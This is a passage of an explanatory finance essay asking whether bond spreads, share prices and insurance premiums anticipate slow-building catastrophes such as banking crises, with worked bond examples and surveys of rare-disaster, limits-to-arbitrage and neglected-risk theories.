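# Do market prices anticipate slow-building catastrophic risks? Evidence from financial crises, wars, natural hazards and orbital debris

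## What a price can and cannot say about a catastrophe

Many catastrophes come from slow-building risks, whose causes accumulate visibly over months or years before any large loss occurs. Banks lend more and more against houses for years before the loans go bad, the sea gradually rises along a coast, and dead satellites and fragments accumulate in orbit. The banks, houses and satellites have owners and insurers, so one might expect share prices, house prices and insurance premiums to move while the danger grows. This follows from the efficient-markets hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so that nobody can use that information to earn abnormal returns.

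Policy makers who want early-warning systems for financial crises often consider market prices as an indicator, as *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) points out. Before weighing the evidence on whether prices do move early, it helps to know how a small chance of a large loss affects a price, and how much an observer can infer about that risk from the price.

### A bond with a 2% chance of disaster

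Suppose a bond promises to pay 100 in one year, but there is a 2% chance that a catastrophe hits the borrower and the holder receives only 40, a loss of 60. The expected loss is 2% of 60, or 1.2, so the expected payment is 98.8. If a safe government bond yields 4%, a certain 100 next year costs 96.15 today. A buyer who cares only about the average payoff will pay 98.8 divided by 1.04, or 95.00, for the risky bond. The possible catastrophe lowers the price by 1.15.

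Bond traders usually talk about yields instead. At 95.00 the bond yields 5.26% if it pays in full, which is 1.26 percentage points more than the safe bond. This gap between the yields of a risky bond and a safer one is called the credit spread. Ghaderi, Plante and colleagues (2025), in *Pricing of Corporate Bonds*, computed it for American companies back to 1895 by subtracting the yield on Treasury bonds of matching maturity. The median spread peaked at over 8 points in the Great Depression and at 6 points in 2008.

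Few buyers care only about averages, though. A catastrophe that makes this bond default may well also push down the holder's shares and put them out of work, and losing 60 in that year hurts more than losing 60 in a good one. So buyers want a higher average return. Suppose they will pay only 93.85. The average payout of 98.8 then gives an average return of about 5.3%. An excess return is the return on an asset minus the return on a safe asset over the same period, and here it averages 1.3 points. That average is the risk premium, which is what holders earn for bearing the risk, beyond the expected loss. The credit spread is now 2.55 points, about double what it was, even though the danger is the same.

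Now consider someone who sees only the price of 93.85, and who knows the safe rate and the size of the possible loss. The obvious thing to do is to work out which chance of disaster, *q*, would make the price fair with no premium:

(100 − 60*q*) / 1.04 = 93.85, so *q* = 4%.

This is the price-implied probability, which mixes the true chance with the risk premium. The true chance was 2%. The price gives only one equation for these two unknowns, so every row below fits the same price.

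| True chance of losing 60 | Expected payment | Average return at 93.85 | Risk premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4 | 5.9% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 98.8 | 5.3% | 1.3 |
| 4% | 97.6 | 4.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 97.0 | 3.4% | −0.6 |

In the last row the buyers have underestimated the danger, and in the first they are either very cautious or too pessimistic. We cannot tell from the price which of these explanations is right.

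Researchers who have default records as well as prices can attempt the split. *Corporate Bond Default Risk*, by Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2010), did so for American non-financial companies from 1866 to 2008. About 1.5% of the market by value defaulted in an average year. Assuming that holders lose half their money in a default, they lost 0.75 percentage points a year, while spreads averaged 1.53 points. Spreads were therefore about twice the expected loss, roughly as in the 93.85 example. The ratio can be far larger for fairly safe bonds. *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, by Hull, Predescu and White, found that the price-implied probability of default for seven-year A-rated bonds was almost ten times the historical one.

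The premium also changes over time. Using American data from 1973 to 2011, *What Drives the Cross-Section of Credit Spreads?* (Nozawa, 2017) attributed most of the movement over time in the market-wide spread to risk premiums rather than changing expectations of loss. Specialists still disagree about how much of a spread needs explaining. *The Myth of the Credit Spread Puzzle* (Feldhütter and Schaefer, 2018) reported that a standard model of default matches spreads on the safer, investment-grade bonds well. A reply, *Is the credit spread puzzle a myth?*, reverses that result by using the market value of companies' debt in the model instead of its book value.

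Krishnamurthy and Muir (2017), in *How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis*, treat the credit spread as the probability of a large loss implied by prices, multiplied by the expected size of that loss. They note that when spreads fall during a lending boom, investors may be charging less for risk, may sensibly believe a crisis is unlikely, or may be mistakenly optimistic.

### Insurance policies and shares

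An insurance premium gives the same information more directly. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay the bondholder 60 if the catastrophe comes, for a premium due at the end of the year. (Traders call such contracts on bonds credit default swaps.) The bond and the insurance together are certain to pay 100, so they should cost the same as a safe bond. With the bond at 93.85, the premium works out at 2.4. Dividing that by the payout of 60 gives 4% again. Half of the premium covers the expected claim of 1.2, and the other half pays the insurer for taking the risk. A real insurer would spend some of that second half on staff, offices and idle capital.

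A share price is much harder to interpret, because a share has no fixed payoff and its price combines the chance of catastrophe with every other forecast about the firm. Suppose buyers expect a share to be worth 110 next year in normal times and 50 if the catastrophe comes. If the chance of catastrophe doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected value drops from 108.8 to 107.6, or 1.1%, and a share can move that far in an afternoon without any identifiable cause. If buyers also raise their normal-times forecast from 110 to 111.25, the price doesn't move.

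Share prices may still reflect the danger. Barro, in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, estimated the chance of economic disaster from the contractions of the two world wars and the Great Depression, and argued that this chance can explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. But his argument is about averages over a century, so it can't be used to infer the current danger from this month's share price.

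### Warnings weeks ahead and warnings years ahead

How far ahead a price can reflect a danger depends on how long the asset lasts. If the danger is nil for three years and 20% in the fourth, a one-year bond ought to sell at the safe price today, and a one-year insurance policy ought to cost almost nothing. Both prices would be correct, but neither would reflect the later danger. A ten-year bond, a house or a share is exposed to the fourth year, so its price ought to fall now. Cheap annual insurance, on its own, is therefore weak evidence that insurers have missed a distant danger.

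How useful a warning is also depends on who needs it. Suppose buyers put a bond's chance of default at 2% until three weeks before the default and then at 30%, which would cut the bond's price by about a sixth. A trader can do a lot in three weeks, but a government that wants banks to hold more capital, or a town that wants a sea wall, needs years. Markets can therefore anticipate a catastrophe too late for governments or towns to prepare for it.

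### Three tests

Researchers have three main ways of checking whether buyers took a danger into account, and all of them can go wrong.

A natural first test is whether prices moved before the shock, but the shock can be hard to date. Krishnamurthy and Muir found that spreads look less unusually low before banking crises when the crisis dates come from the list by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. That list tends to date crises later, probably after spreads have already risen. Dating a shock a year later can make a price that reacted late appear to have moved early. The test should also count false alarms, because a price that falls before every disaster is a weak warning if it also falls many times when no disaster follows.

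The exposure test compares the prices of two assets on the same day to check whether the one more exposed to the danger is cheaper. Interest rates and the general mood affect both assets, so they largely drop out. If the chance of losing 60 is 2% for one bond and 0.5% for another, the exposed bond should cost 95.00 and the other 95.87. *Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices* (2020) applies the idea to shares. It sorts firms by how well they can withstand a disaster and uses option prices to estimate the return that investors expect on each group. At the end of March 2020, the less resilient firms' shares still carried a premium in expected return. The test can easily miss that a danger is underpriced. If buyers wrongly put the chances at 0.4% and 0.1%, the exposed bond is still cheaper, but by 0.17 instead of 0.87. The difference has the right sign even though buyers have priced only a fifth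 of the danger. Only an outside estimate of the true chances would reveal the mistake.

The returns test checks whether holders earned a fair average return for the risk they took or predictably poor returns. Baron and Xiong explain the logic for bank shares. If shareholders notice that a lending boom has made a crash more likely, they will immediately pay less for the shares, and those who buy at the lower price will earn more on average, even after counting crashes. If average returns are instead lower after the chance of a crash rises, that suggests shareholders neglected the risk. In the bond example, buyers who overlook the 2% risk pay 96.15, the price of a safe bond, and earn 2.75% on average, when a safe bond would have earned them 4%.

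A low but positive premium is weak evidence that investors overlooked a risk, since people who are more willing to take risks may accept one. Baron and Xiong therefore focus on whether the average excess return was *negative*. People accept a negative average return on fire insurance because it pays out when they need the money. Bank shares tend to lose value when investors most need money, and nobody has to hold them during a boom, so a negative average return is harder to explain by a willingness to take risks.

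### Hindsight

After a disaster, the price from the day before nearly always looks wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public judges experts in the same way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

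Judging forecasts only on disasters means picking cases by their outcome, which rewards people who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, most of them between −2 and 2, and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all the cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35.

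The remedy is to group the cases by forecast. If somebody gives a 10% chance of a financial crisis in each of a number of years, a crisis should follow in about 10% of them (Tichy 2023, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*). For prices, that means collecting all the years in which the price implied a 2% chance of disaster and counting the disasters, rather than collecting the disasters and looking up the price. Krishnamurthy and Muir say that their regressions that start from known crises show that spreads were low before crises, but not that low spreads forecast them. Spreads may also have been low, and correctly so, in many calm years.

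A price that implied a 2% chance of an event is therefore not refuted when the event happens. If fifty unrelated dangers each have a true chance of 2% a year, and each is correctly priced, the chance that at least one strikes in a given year is 64%. In most years, then, somebody will ask why the market missed a danger that it had priced correctly.

Hindsight can also affect the statistics more subtly, when a researcher uses data that nobody had at the time. For example, a lending boom may look extreme only in comparison with later decades. Baron and Xiong avoid this by calling a boom large only when it exceeds 95% of that country's earlier observations. They also checked whether investors could have seen the data, and found that bank balance sheets were published at least once a year in every country they studied.

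### The peso problem

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a risk was mispriced because the disaster did not happen during the period studied. Mexico held its currency at a fixed rate to the dollar for more than twenty years, yet deposits in Mexican banks paid noticeably more interest than deposits in American ones. The extra interest seemed to carry no risk. In 1976 the government let the peso float and it fell by 46%. A yearly chance of just 2% of such a fall would justify nearly one extra percentage point of interest every year, even in years when the peso held. Economists have since used the term "peso problem" for the difficulty of telling a mispriced risk from a correctly priced rare event that did not occur in the sample. In the words of the Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000), prices that allow for extreme possibilities can "make financial markets look flawed,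 even if they are not."

Suppose buyers of the bond pay exactly 95.00 each year, the fair price with no premium. In any year without a catastrophe the holder earns 5.26%, which is 1.26 points more than the safe bond. The chance of twenty such years in a row is 67%. An economist with those twenty years of data would report a steady excess return for no visible risk and might conclude that buyers are irrationally timid, even though the true average excess return is zero. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM* makes the equivalent point about a standard model of how investors trade off risk against consumption. Estimates of investors' risk aversion are implausible if they feared a catastrophe that did not occur in the data.

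Short samples can also err the other way. *Reconstructing a Century of U.S. Corporate Bonds* (Ghaderi, Plante and colleagues, 2026) found a sizeable premium for credit risk over 128 years that recent samples had missed. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Credit Risk Is Factored in Corporate Bond Spreads*, the estimated premium was above the average spread from 1947 to 1985 and well below it from 1986 to 2022. The article attributes the earlier results to an unrepresentative half-century and a measurement error. Researchers had compared bonds that companies can repay early with longer-running Treasury bonds, which distorts the result when interest rates fall for decades.

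### How many disasters it takes

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2%, another puts it at 4%, and an observer finds them equally credible. If the catastrophe happens, the observer should raise the probability that the second analyst is right only to two in three, because the event was twice as likely under that analyst's estimate. A quiet year is weaker evidence in the other direction, and it would take about 34 in a row to bring the observer back to even odds.

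A century of records isn't enough to tell a 2% annual risk from a 4% one either. On average the first produces two events and the second four, but the 2% risk has a 14% chance of producing four or more, and the 4% risk has a 23% chance of producing two or fewer. With a thousand separate cases, the expected counts are 20 and 40, give or take about 5, and the two risks are easy to tell apart. Krishnamurthy and Muir therefore used 150 years of bond prices from 19 countries, noting that the United States alone has had only two significant financial crises in the last century.

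However, if one shock can make a thousand bonds default, they don't count as a thousand separate cases. Giesecke and colleagues found that defaults cluster heavily. From 1873 to 1875, after the railway boom, bonds worth 36% of the American corporate market defaulted, compared with about 13% in the worst three years of the Great Depression. Many exposed assets on one day are enough for the exposure test, which checks only whether buyers distinguished the more dangerous assets from the less dangerous ones. To learn whether the shared chance of disaster was priced correctly, a researcher needs many disasters, or at least many separate occasions when one could have happened. Baron and Xiong had more than 4,000 quarterly observations from 20 countries between 1920 and 2012, but when they grouped the large lending booms into distinct historical episodes, they found only 19.

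## Theory: why prices should anticipate slow-building risks, and why they might not

Because there are so few disasters to count, how economists read the price record depends a good deal on what they expect prices to do. There is a strong argument that prices should fall as a danger grows. Suppose the bond from the earlier example, which has a 2% chance of losing 60, sells for 96.15, the price of a safe bond. Its expected payment makes it worth only 95.00. A trader who has noticed the danger can sell the bond short, which means she borrows it, sells it, and buys it back later to return it to the lender. If she puts the proceeds into safe bonds, she makes 1.15 in today's money on average, and she can keep selling at a profit until the price has dropped to 95.00. One trader with enough money could do this alone, so the price can be right even if nearly everyone who holds the bond has never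 thought about the catastrophe.

Eugene Fama, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, built the efficient-markets hypothesis on this kind of competition. He wrote in 1970 that prices in an efficient market "fully reflect" available information. Cochrane (2013), in *Eugene Fama*, explains that traders who get a signal that an asset will be worth more bid for it until the price reflects the news. Fama's version is milder than critics often assume. In conversation with Walker, in *Eugene Fama*, he rejected the idea that prices must follow a random walk, and suggested asking whom the market is efficient for. Insiders often have information that prices don't yet contain, but he thinks the general public and nearly all professionals do not. Slow-building risks should be an easy case for this theory, because the evidence of the danger is public.

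### Fear of disaster in calm times

Rare-disaster models estimate how much a small chance of catastrophe should lower prices in years when none occurs. They were first developed to explain why American shares had returned so much more than short-term debt. Between 1889 and 1978, shares returned about 7% a year after inflation and short-term debt less than 1%. *Solving the Equity Risk Premium Puzzle* (Kashyap, 2018) recounts how Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed in 1985 that a standard model could explain a gap of at most 0.4 percentage points. In 1988 Thomas Rietz added a rare crash to the model's good and bad years, and the model could then produce the whole gap.

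The arithmetic is simple if we ignore ordinary ups and downs:

risk premium = *p* × *b* × (*m* − 1)

Here *p* is the yearly chance of disaster, *b* is the share of its value that the asset loses, and *m* is how many times more an extra dollar is worth to investors in a disaster than in a normal year. Tsai and Wachter (2015), in *Disaster Risk and Its Implications for Asset Pricing*, take a 1% chance of a 25% loss, roughly the fall in American consumption in the Great Depression, and a premium of 4.8 percentage points. These figures require an *m* of about 20, or a risk aversion of 10.5 on the scale economists use. Tsai and Wachter admit that many people would call this too high, but if we treat the Depression as an ordinary fluctuation, we need a risk aversion of 102 to explain the same premium. The bond price of 93.85 in the earlier example required an *m* of only about 2.

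Rietz's idea got little attention until Barro counted actual disasters. In 35 countries over the twentieth century, he found 60 falls of 15% or more in output per person, a chance of 1.7% a year for each country. The average fall was 29%. Of the 20 rich countries in his sample, only Switzerland and the United Kingdom had no such fall.

A serious objection is that the losses of the Great Depression came over about four years, not all at once. Replacing a 1% chance of losing 25% at once with a 4% chance of losing 7% cuts the premium from 4.8 points to about 0.3. Tsai and Wachter reply that bad years come in clusters. If investors also dislike waiting a long time to learn how bad things will get, the premium returns to about its former size. The theory then depends on an assumption about investors' preferences that is hard to check independently.

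The more important limitation for slow-building risks is that Rietz and Barro keep the chance of disaster constant. Shares in their models are always somewhat cheap, and they don't get cheaper as a disaster approaches. Xavier Gabaix (2012), in *Variable Rare Disasters*, let the severity of the possible loss change over time, and Jessica Wachter (2013) let the yearly chance change. Prices in these models drop when the danger rises and recover when it recedes. This also helps explain why share prices swing so much more than dividends.

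Even then, share prices need not fall when the danger rises. In the simplest version of the model, with ordinary levels of risk aversion, a higher chance of disaster makes shares *more* expensive, because people want to save more for the bad year and a share that keeps 75% of its value still helps them do so. In Wachter's model, prices fall because the model separates people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven spending over time, and because dividends fall further than consumption. So in a rational market, general share prices might fall only slightly, or might rise, as the danger grows. This is less of a problem for the exposure test, which compares two assets on the same day.

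### Fama's defence after 2008

Many people thought the 2008 financial crisis refuted the efficient-markets hypothesis. Some critics also blamed the hypothesis for the crisis, arguing that investors who trusted prices had stopped checking what assets were worth. Fama answered on his blog that most investing is done by active managers, who don't believe markets are efficient. Fox, in *Are finance professors to blame for the financial crisis (Part 2)?*, agrees with him about investors but thinks the criticism applies better to regulators. He cites Adair Turner, then chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority, who said the hypothesis had been "in the DNA" of his agency and of regulators elsewhere.

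Fama told a 2012 conference that one can't reject the idea that an economic disaster caused the financial one in 2008, rather than the reverse, according to CFA Institute's *Unapologetic after All These Years* (2012). Financial Advisor's *Fama Says Markets Were Demonstrably Efficient in 2008-09* reports that he later called markets "demonstrably efficient" in those years because prices are supposed to fall at the start of a recession. On this account, prices fell in 2008 because the bad news arrived that year.

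This defence is hard to refute, since it fits almost any path of prices unless someone states what the right price would have been. Fama had identified this difficulty decades earlier and named it the joint-hypothesis problem. Nobody can test whether prices reflect all information without a theory of how much return investors should demand for risk, so any such test also tests that theory. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates this with the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly it moves with the whole market. Researchers have found that returns don't fit this model, which could mean that investors misprice shares, that the model measures risk wrongly, or both.

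The same problem arises with slow-building risks, since low returns on bank shares bought during lending booms are consistent with both neglect of risk and a greater willingness to take it. Cochrane (2013) explains that prices alone can't settle such disputes because the chance of a bad outcome and the value of money when it happens enter a price only as a product. Baron and Xiong look for negative average returns for this reason. According to Campbell, Lars Peter Hansen, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Fama and Robert Shiller, also saw an opportunity in the problem. If one assumes that prices are efficient, one can use them to study attitudes to risk.

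Fama accepts that the return investors demand varies through time, but he told Hartley (2025), in *Efficient Markets Hypothesis and Modern Finance*, that nobody on either side had a really convincing account of whether that variation is rational. He also concedes that momentum, the short-lived tendency of rising shares to keep rising, clearly violates his theory. He doubts that anyone can test the housing market. He told Walker that the best house-price indices are moving averages, which build delays into the data. If those indices react slowly to a danger, the delay may therefore come partly from the way statisticians compile them.

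Fama defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable strong decline. His Nobel lecture, as quoted in Alpha Architect's *Are Stock Market Bubbles Identifiable*, denied that there was any "reliable evidence" that stock market declines are ever predictable. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this claim on American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points or more. The 40 cases they found since 1928 had average returns over the next two years that were about the same as the market's, as Fama would expect. However, 21 of the 40 crashed, losing at least 40% at some point in those two years. The crash rate also rose with the size of the earlier gain, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 points to 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150.

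The chance of a crash had therefore clearly risen, but gains in the industries that kept rising offset losses in those that crashed. Greenwood and his colleagues could predict returns better by looking at more than the price. Returns were lower on average when volatility had increased, firms had issued many new shares, young firms had led the gains and the rise had accelerated. Forty cases are few, and four of them were part of the dot-com bubble, but the crash pattern also holds in foreign data. I read this as partial evidence against Fama, because crashes are somewhat predictable, though nobody can tell when prices will peak. In January 2026, Greenwood found high valuations but little acceleration in AI companies' shares, guessed "early bubble", and warned that his signs are far from certain (Alabama Public Radio, 2026).

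### Research costs money

Before selling an overpriced bond, a trader has to find out about the danger, and that research costs money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that this cost rules out perfectly efficient prices. If prices already reflected all information, anyone could learn it from the price for free, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and research would become profitable again. In the paper's model, some traders pay for information and others just watch the price, while random buying and selling stops the price from revealing everything the informed traders know. The number of informed traders adjusts until the gain from research just covers its cost.

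Suppose working out the bond's true risk costs 200,000. If the price is 1.15 too high for each 100 of face value, the trader has to sell about 17 million of the bonds short to cover that cost. If the price is only 0.10 too high, she has to sell 200 million, and she may not find that many to borrow. So we should expect prices to be nearly right in big markets, where traders can profit from correcting large errors, and less accurate in small or obscure ones.

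The cost of research is a poor explanation for a missed financial crisis. Lending totals, house prices and sea levels are public and cheap to look up, and the sums at stake far exceed an analyst's salary. Research costs also don't explain why prices would err in one direction, since investors who know they are poorly informed should overrate dangers about as often as they underrate them.

### The cost of being early

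Limits to arbitrage are the costs and risks that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), point out that traders who specialise in this mostly invest other people's money. Their clients can't easily judge the reasoning behind a trade, so they judge the trader by results. If the price moves further from its proper value, the trader loses money just as the trade becomes more attractive. Clients withdraw their money, and the trader has to close the position at a loss, which pushes the price further in the wrong direction.

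A fund manager who keeps 100 million of clients' money in safe bonds could spend 2% of it, or 2 million, each year on protection that pays 60 million when a catastrophe strikes. The price implies a 2/60, or 3.3%, chance of catastrophe each year, so the protection is cheap if the true chance is higher. If it is 10%, a buyer who can wait indefinitely would pay for ten years on average, spending 20 million to collect 60 million. Ignoring interest, the expected profit is 40 million.

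Now suppose the clients would leave after three years of losing money on the premiums. The chance that the catastrophe comes within those three years is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Otherwise the fund is 6 million poorer and the manager has no clients. The clients would still gain 10.8 million on average, but the manager makes the decision. Suppose she gets a fifth of any profit, and the fees she would earn by keeping her clients beyond the third year are worth 10 million to her. Her expected share of the profit is 3.0 million and her expected loss in fees is 7.3 million, so she doesn't buy the protection.

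| True yearly chance | Chance of a payout within three years | Expected profit, patient buyer | Expected profit, clients who leave after three losing years | Manager's own expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | −40.0 | −2.4 | −8.8 |
| 5% | 14% | 20.0 | 2.9 | −7.0 |
| 10% | 27% | 40.0 | 10.8 | −4.2 |
| 20% | 49% | 50.0 | 24.4 | 0.4 |

*(Amounts in millions.)*

The manager buys only if the true chance is above about 19%. If it is between 3.3% and 19%, she knows that the protection is too cheap but doesn't buy it, even when the price implies less than a fifth of the true chance. The threshold would be lower if the fees at stake were smaller. If they were worth less than about 1.2 million, she would even buy protection that is slightly too expensive, because she shares in the profits but not in the losses.

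Slow-building risks are especially hard for short sellers to bet on, because the danger is low at first. If a catastrophe can't happen for three years and then becomes likely, the proper price of a ten-year bond drops today. But a trader who sells that bond short today may have to hold the position for three years before events prove her right, unless other traders reach the same view sooner. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) describes traders who all know that a price is too high but don't know how many others have noticed. It can be rational for each of them to keep holding the asset for a while as its price rises. In the 21 run-ups that ended in a crash, Greenwood and his colleagues found that prices peaked on average six months after the industry first qualified as a possible bubble, and rose another 30% in between. Some investors who bet against subprime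 mortgages before 2008 had trouble with impatient clients.

The best reply is that these limits concern people who bet against an asset. Someone who already owns the exposed bond can sell it without borrowing anything or paying a yearly premium. A pension fund manager who sells early may still trail her rivals by 30% and lose clients, but a family investing its own money has no clients to lose. Fama similarly argues that although nobody can sell houses short, buyers and sellers both have reason to investigate because they want a good price. Limits to arbitrage can explain why a wrong price lasts, but not why so many owners are content to hold the asset at that price.

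### Debt that nobody needs to examine

*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, by Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström, argues that debt is useful largely because its buyers don't have to investigate it. This suggests one reason bond prices might not anticipate slow-building risks.

Suppose a company's assets have a 2% chance of turning out to be worth 40, and otherwise equal chances of being worth 110 or 190. A bond that promises 100 pays 40 in the worst case and 100 in the other two, or 98.8 on average. A claim on about two-thirds of the assets also pays 98.8 on average. A buyer who learned the outcome in advance and refused to overpay would gain an average of 13.8 on the two-thirds claim, because its value differs in all three cases, but only 1.2 on the bond. If an investigation costs 3, nobody will investigate the bond. People can then trade it almost like cash, without fearing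 that the other side knows more than they do.

Then bad public news raises the chance of the worst case to 10%. The bond's average payment drops to 94, but the value of learning the outcome in advance jumps from 1.2 to 5.4, enough to justify an investigation. Buyers who haven't investigated have to worry that the seller has, and may refuse to buy even at 94. The bond's price can therefore be steady for years and then collapse, or trading can stop altogether, after news that would hardly move a share price. Gorton (2008), in *The Panic of 2007*, sees this kind of failure in subprime mortgage bonds. Institutional buyers couldn't trace the risks through the chain of securities, and when house prices fell, lenders couldn't tell who held the losses and so pulled back from nearly everyone.

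This mechanism explains sudden crashes in bonds better than the others do, but it does not easily explain prices in the years before a crash. Checking the loans behind one bond is expensive, while a nationwide lending boom is reported in the newspapers. The issuing bank's shareholders also have good reason to investigate, because they bear the first losses. If their shares don't fall while the danger grows, the design of debt cannot be the only reason.

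### Limited liability and rescues

The people who set a price may also expect somebody else to bear the loss. Imagine a bank funded with 5 from shareholders and 95 from lenders. It can make a bet with a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of losing 60, for an average loss of 0.22. The shareholders can't lose more than their 5, so on average they gain 0.88. Lenders bear the other 55 of the loss, and if they understood the bet they would charge an extra 1.1 for it, leaving the shareholders with an average loss of 0.22.

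But if lenders expect the government to repay them, they won't charge extra for the risk, and the bank will take the bet. It will also pay more for the risky asset than a careful buyer would, and if enough banks do the same, they will set the asset's price. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale reach a similar result in *Bubbles and Crises* (2000) without assuming a government rescue. They assume instead that lenders can't see what their borrowers buy.

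Expected rescues worry Fama as well. He told the 2012 conference that institutions that are too big to fail have debt "priced as if it was riskless", which makes it easy for them to expand. He suggested that banks have a capital ratio of about 25% so that their debt really would be riskless. These prices are consistent with his theory, because a low yield on a bank's bonds is correct if the government will pay. But the yield then reflects the government's intentions and reveals very little about the bank.

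However, rescues tend to protect lenders much better than shareholders. Shareholders who understand the subsidy will pay more for their shares but should still earn a fair return on average. Expected rescues can therefore explain low yields on bank debt and high prices for bank shares, but not why buyers of those shares would predictably lose money. This is one advantage of the test Baron and Xiong applied to bank shareholders.

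### Neglected risks

A simpler explanation is that people don't think about the danger. In *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012), Nicola Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny describe investors who consider only the scenarios that come most readily to mind. After some quiet years, buyers of our bond may picture a good year and a mild downturn but overlook the catastrophe. They pay 96.15, believing the bond is safe. Banks notice the demand and create more such bonds, so the neglect increases the danger. Eventually some modest news reminds investors of the catastrophe. They realise that they own something they never wanted, and they all try to sell it to a few banks that can't absorb it.

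Pedro Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer made the mistake more precise in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2018). They assume that people exaggerate whatever the latest news has made more likely. Applied loosely to the chance of default, their formula is:

believed chance = rational chance + *θ* × (change in the rational chance)

When *θ* is zero, beliefs are rational. Suppose *θ* is 1, and good news lowers the rational chance from 3% to 2%. Investors then believe the chance is 1%, and buyers who care only about averages pay 95.58 for the bond instead of 95.00. If there is no news the next year, the change is zero, beliefs return to 2%, and the bond loses 0.58 relative to its fair value although nothing bad has happened. Extrapolation therefore has a testable implication, that a run of good news makes prices too high and disappointment follows on average. It is one possible explanation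 for the low credit spreads that economists have found before financial crises.

Fama is sceptical of behavioural theories of this kind. He accepts that psychologists describe individuals well but denies that their findings carry over to markets. In 2012 he complained that behavioural economists have one story for momentum and another for reversals, which he called "too flexible". That is a fair objection to much of the literature, but it is weaker against a formula with a single parameter, which must predict low returns after good news and high returns after bad news. Neglect alone can't explain lasting mispricing, however. If a few people do see the danger, they should profit from everybody else's mistake until the price is right, so the theory also needs limits to arbitrage.

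### Too few disasters to learn from

Rational investors may also not know how likely a catastrophe is, though the models of Rietz and Barro assume they do. Tsai and Wachter note that if the yearly chance of disaster were 10%, the chance of America's 65 calm years after the Second World War would be only about one in a thousand, so we can rule out 10%. Smaller chances, like the 2% and 4% in the earlier comparison, are much harder to tell apart, so sensible people can disagree about them for a lifetime. Investors will revise their estimates after a warning or a near miss, and prices will drift with those estimates.

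*Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices* uses this idea to separate three possibilities for the pandemic of 2020. If investors had never considered a pandemic, resilient firms, whose staff can work apart, should have earned the same returns beforehand as other firms. If investors had known the risk and priced it, resilient firms should have earned less, because people pay extra for safety. If investors were gradually learning about the risk, perhaps from the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and Bill Gates's warning in 2015, they should have moved money into resilient firms, which would then have earned more. Resilient firms did earn more between 2014 and 2019, by about as much as during the 2020 outbreak. This suggests that investors were learning, but many resilient firms were technology companies, which investors had plenty of other reasons to buy. The usual statistical adjustments for risk may not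 remove the effect of those reasons.

Scarce data also can't easily explain why investors would underrate a danger. Kashyap describes a 2007 paper in which Martin Weitzman argued that past records can never teach investors the full structure of the economy. In his theory, this ignorance makes investors more cautious, and they demand a higher premium because they can't rule out something worse than anything on record. If anything, then, rational investors aware of their ignorance would price exposed assets too low by the standard of the historical record.

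### Prices before, during and after a shock

How prices move around a shock can help to tell these theories apart. The predictions below are for the price of a long-lived asset that the danger threatens directly, relative to a similar asset that it doesn't threaten.

| Theory | While the danger grows | When the shock comes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient prices, constant chance of disaster (Rietz, Barro) | A steady discount that doesn't change | The price falls by the size of the loss | The old discount returns |
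| Efficient prices, changing danger (Gabaix, Wachter) | The discount widens along with the danger | A smaller fall, because part of it has already happened | The discount shrinks if the danger recedes |
| Costly research | The discount widens, with random errors both ways | The remaining error disappears | Errors return, largest in small markets |
| Limits to arbitrage | Little movement until the shock looks close | A sharp fall, perhaps too far, as losing funds sell | High returns for buyers who still have cash |
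| Debt that nobody examines | Bonds stay flat, while shares may fall | Bonds drop suddenly or stop trading | Buyers investigate, or demand safer debt |
| Expected rescues | Bank bonds look safe, while bank shares earn fair returns | Bonds fall only if the rescue is in doubt | Bonds recover once the government pays |
| Neglect and extrapolation | Too small a discount, shrinking after good news, and poor average returns | A larger fall than the news justifies | Too large a discount, which then fades |
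| Learning from scarce data | The discount widens in steps after warnings and near misses | The price falls, and investors revise the odds | A larger discount than before the shock |

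## Statistical studies of prices before banking crises

Banking crises are a good test of these predictions because lending statistics show the danger building up, many countries have had several crises, and records of bond and share prices go back to the nineteenth century. If investors adjust prices as the danger grows, they should charge companies more to borrow and pay less for bank shares during a lending boom. Researchers who pool many crises mostly find the opposite.

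### Credit spreads across countries

For 1869 to 1929, Krishnamurthy and Muir took the prices of 4,464 bonds traded on the London Stock Exchange from a monthly publication of *The Economist*. Railways, governments and companies from many countries borrowed there. They treated the 10% of each country's bonds with the lowest yields as safe and measured how much more the other bonds yielded. For later years they relied mainly on central banks and commercial databases.

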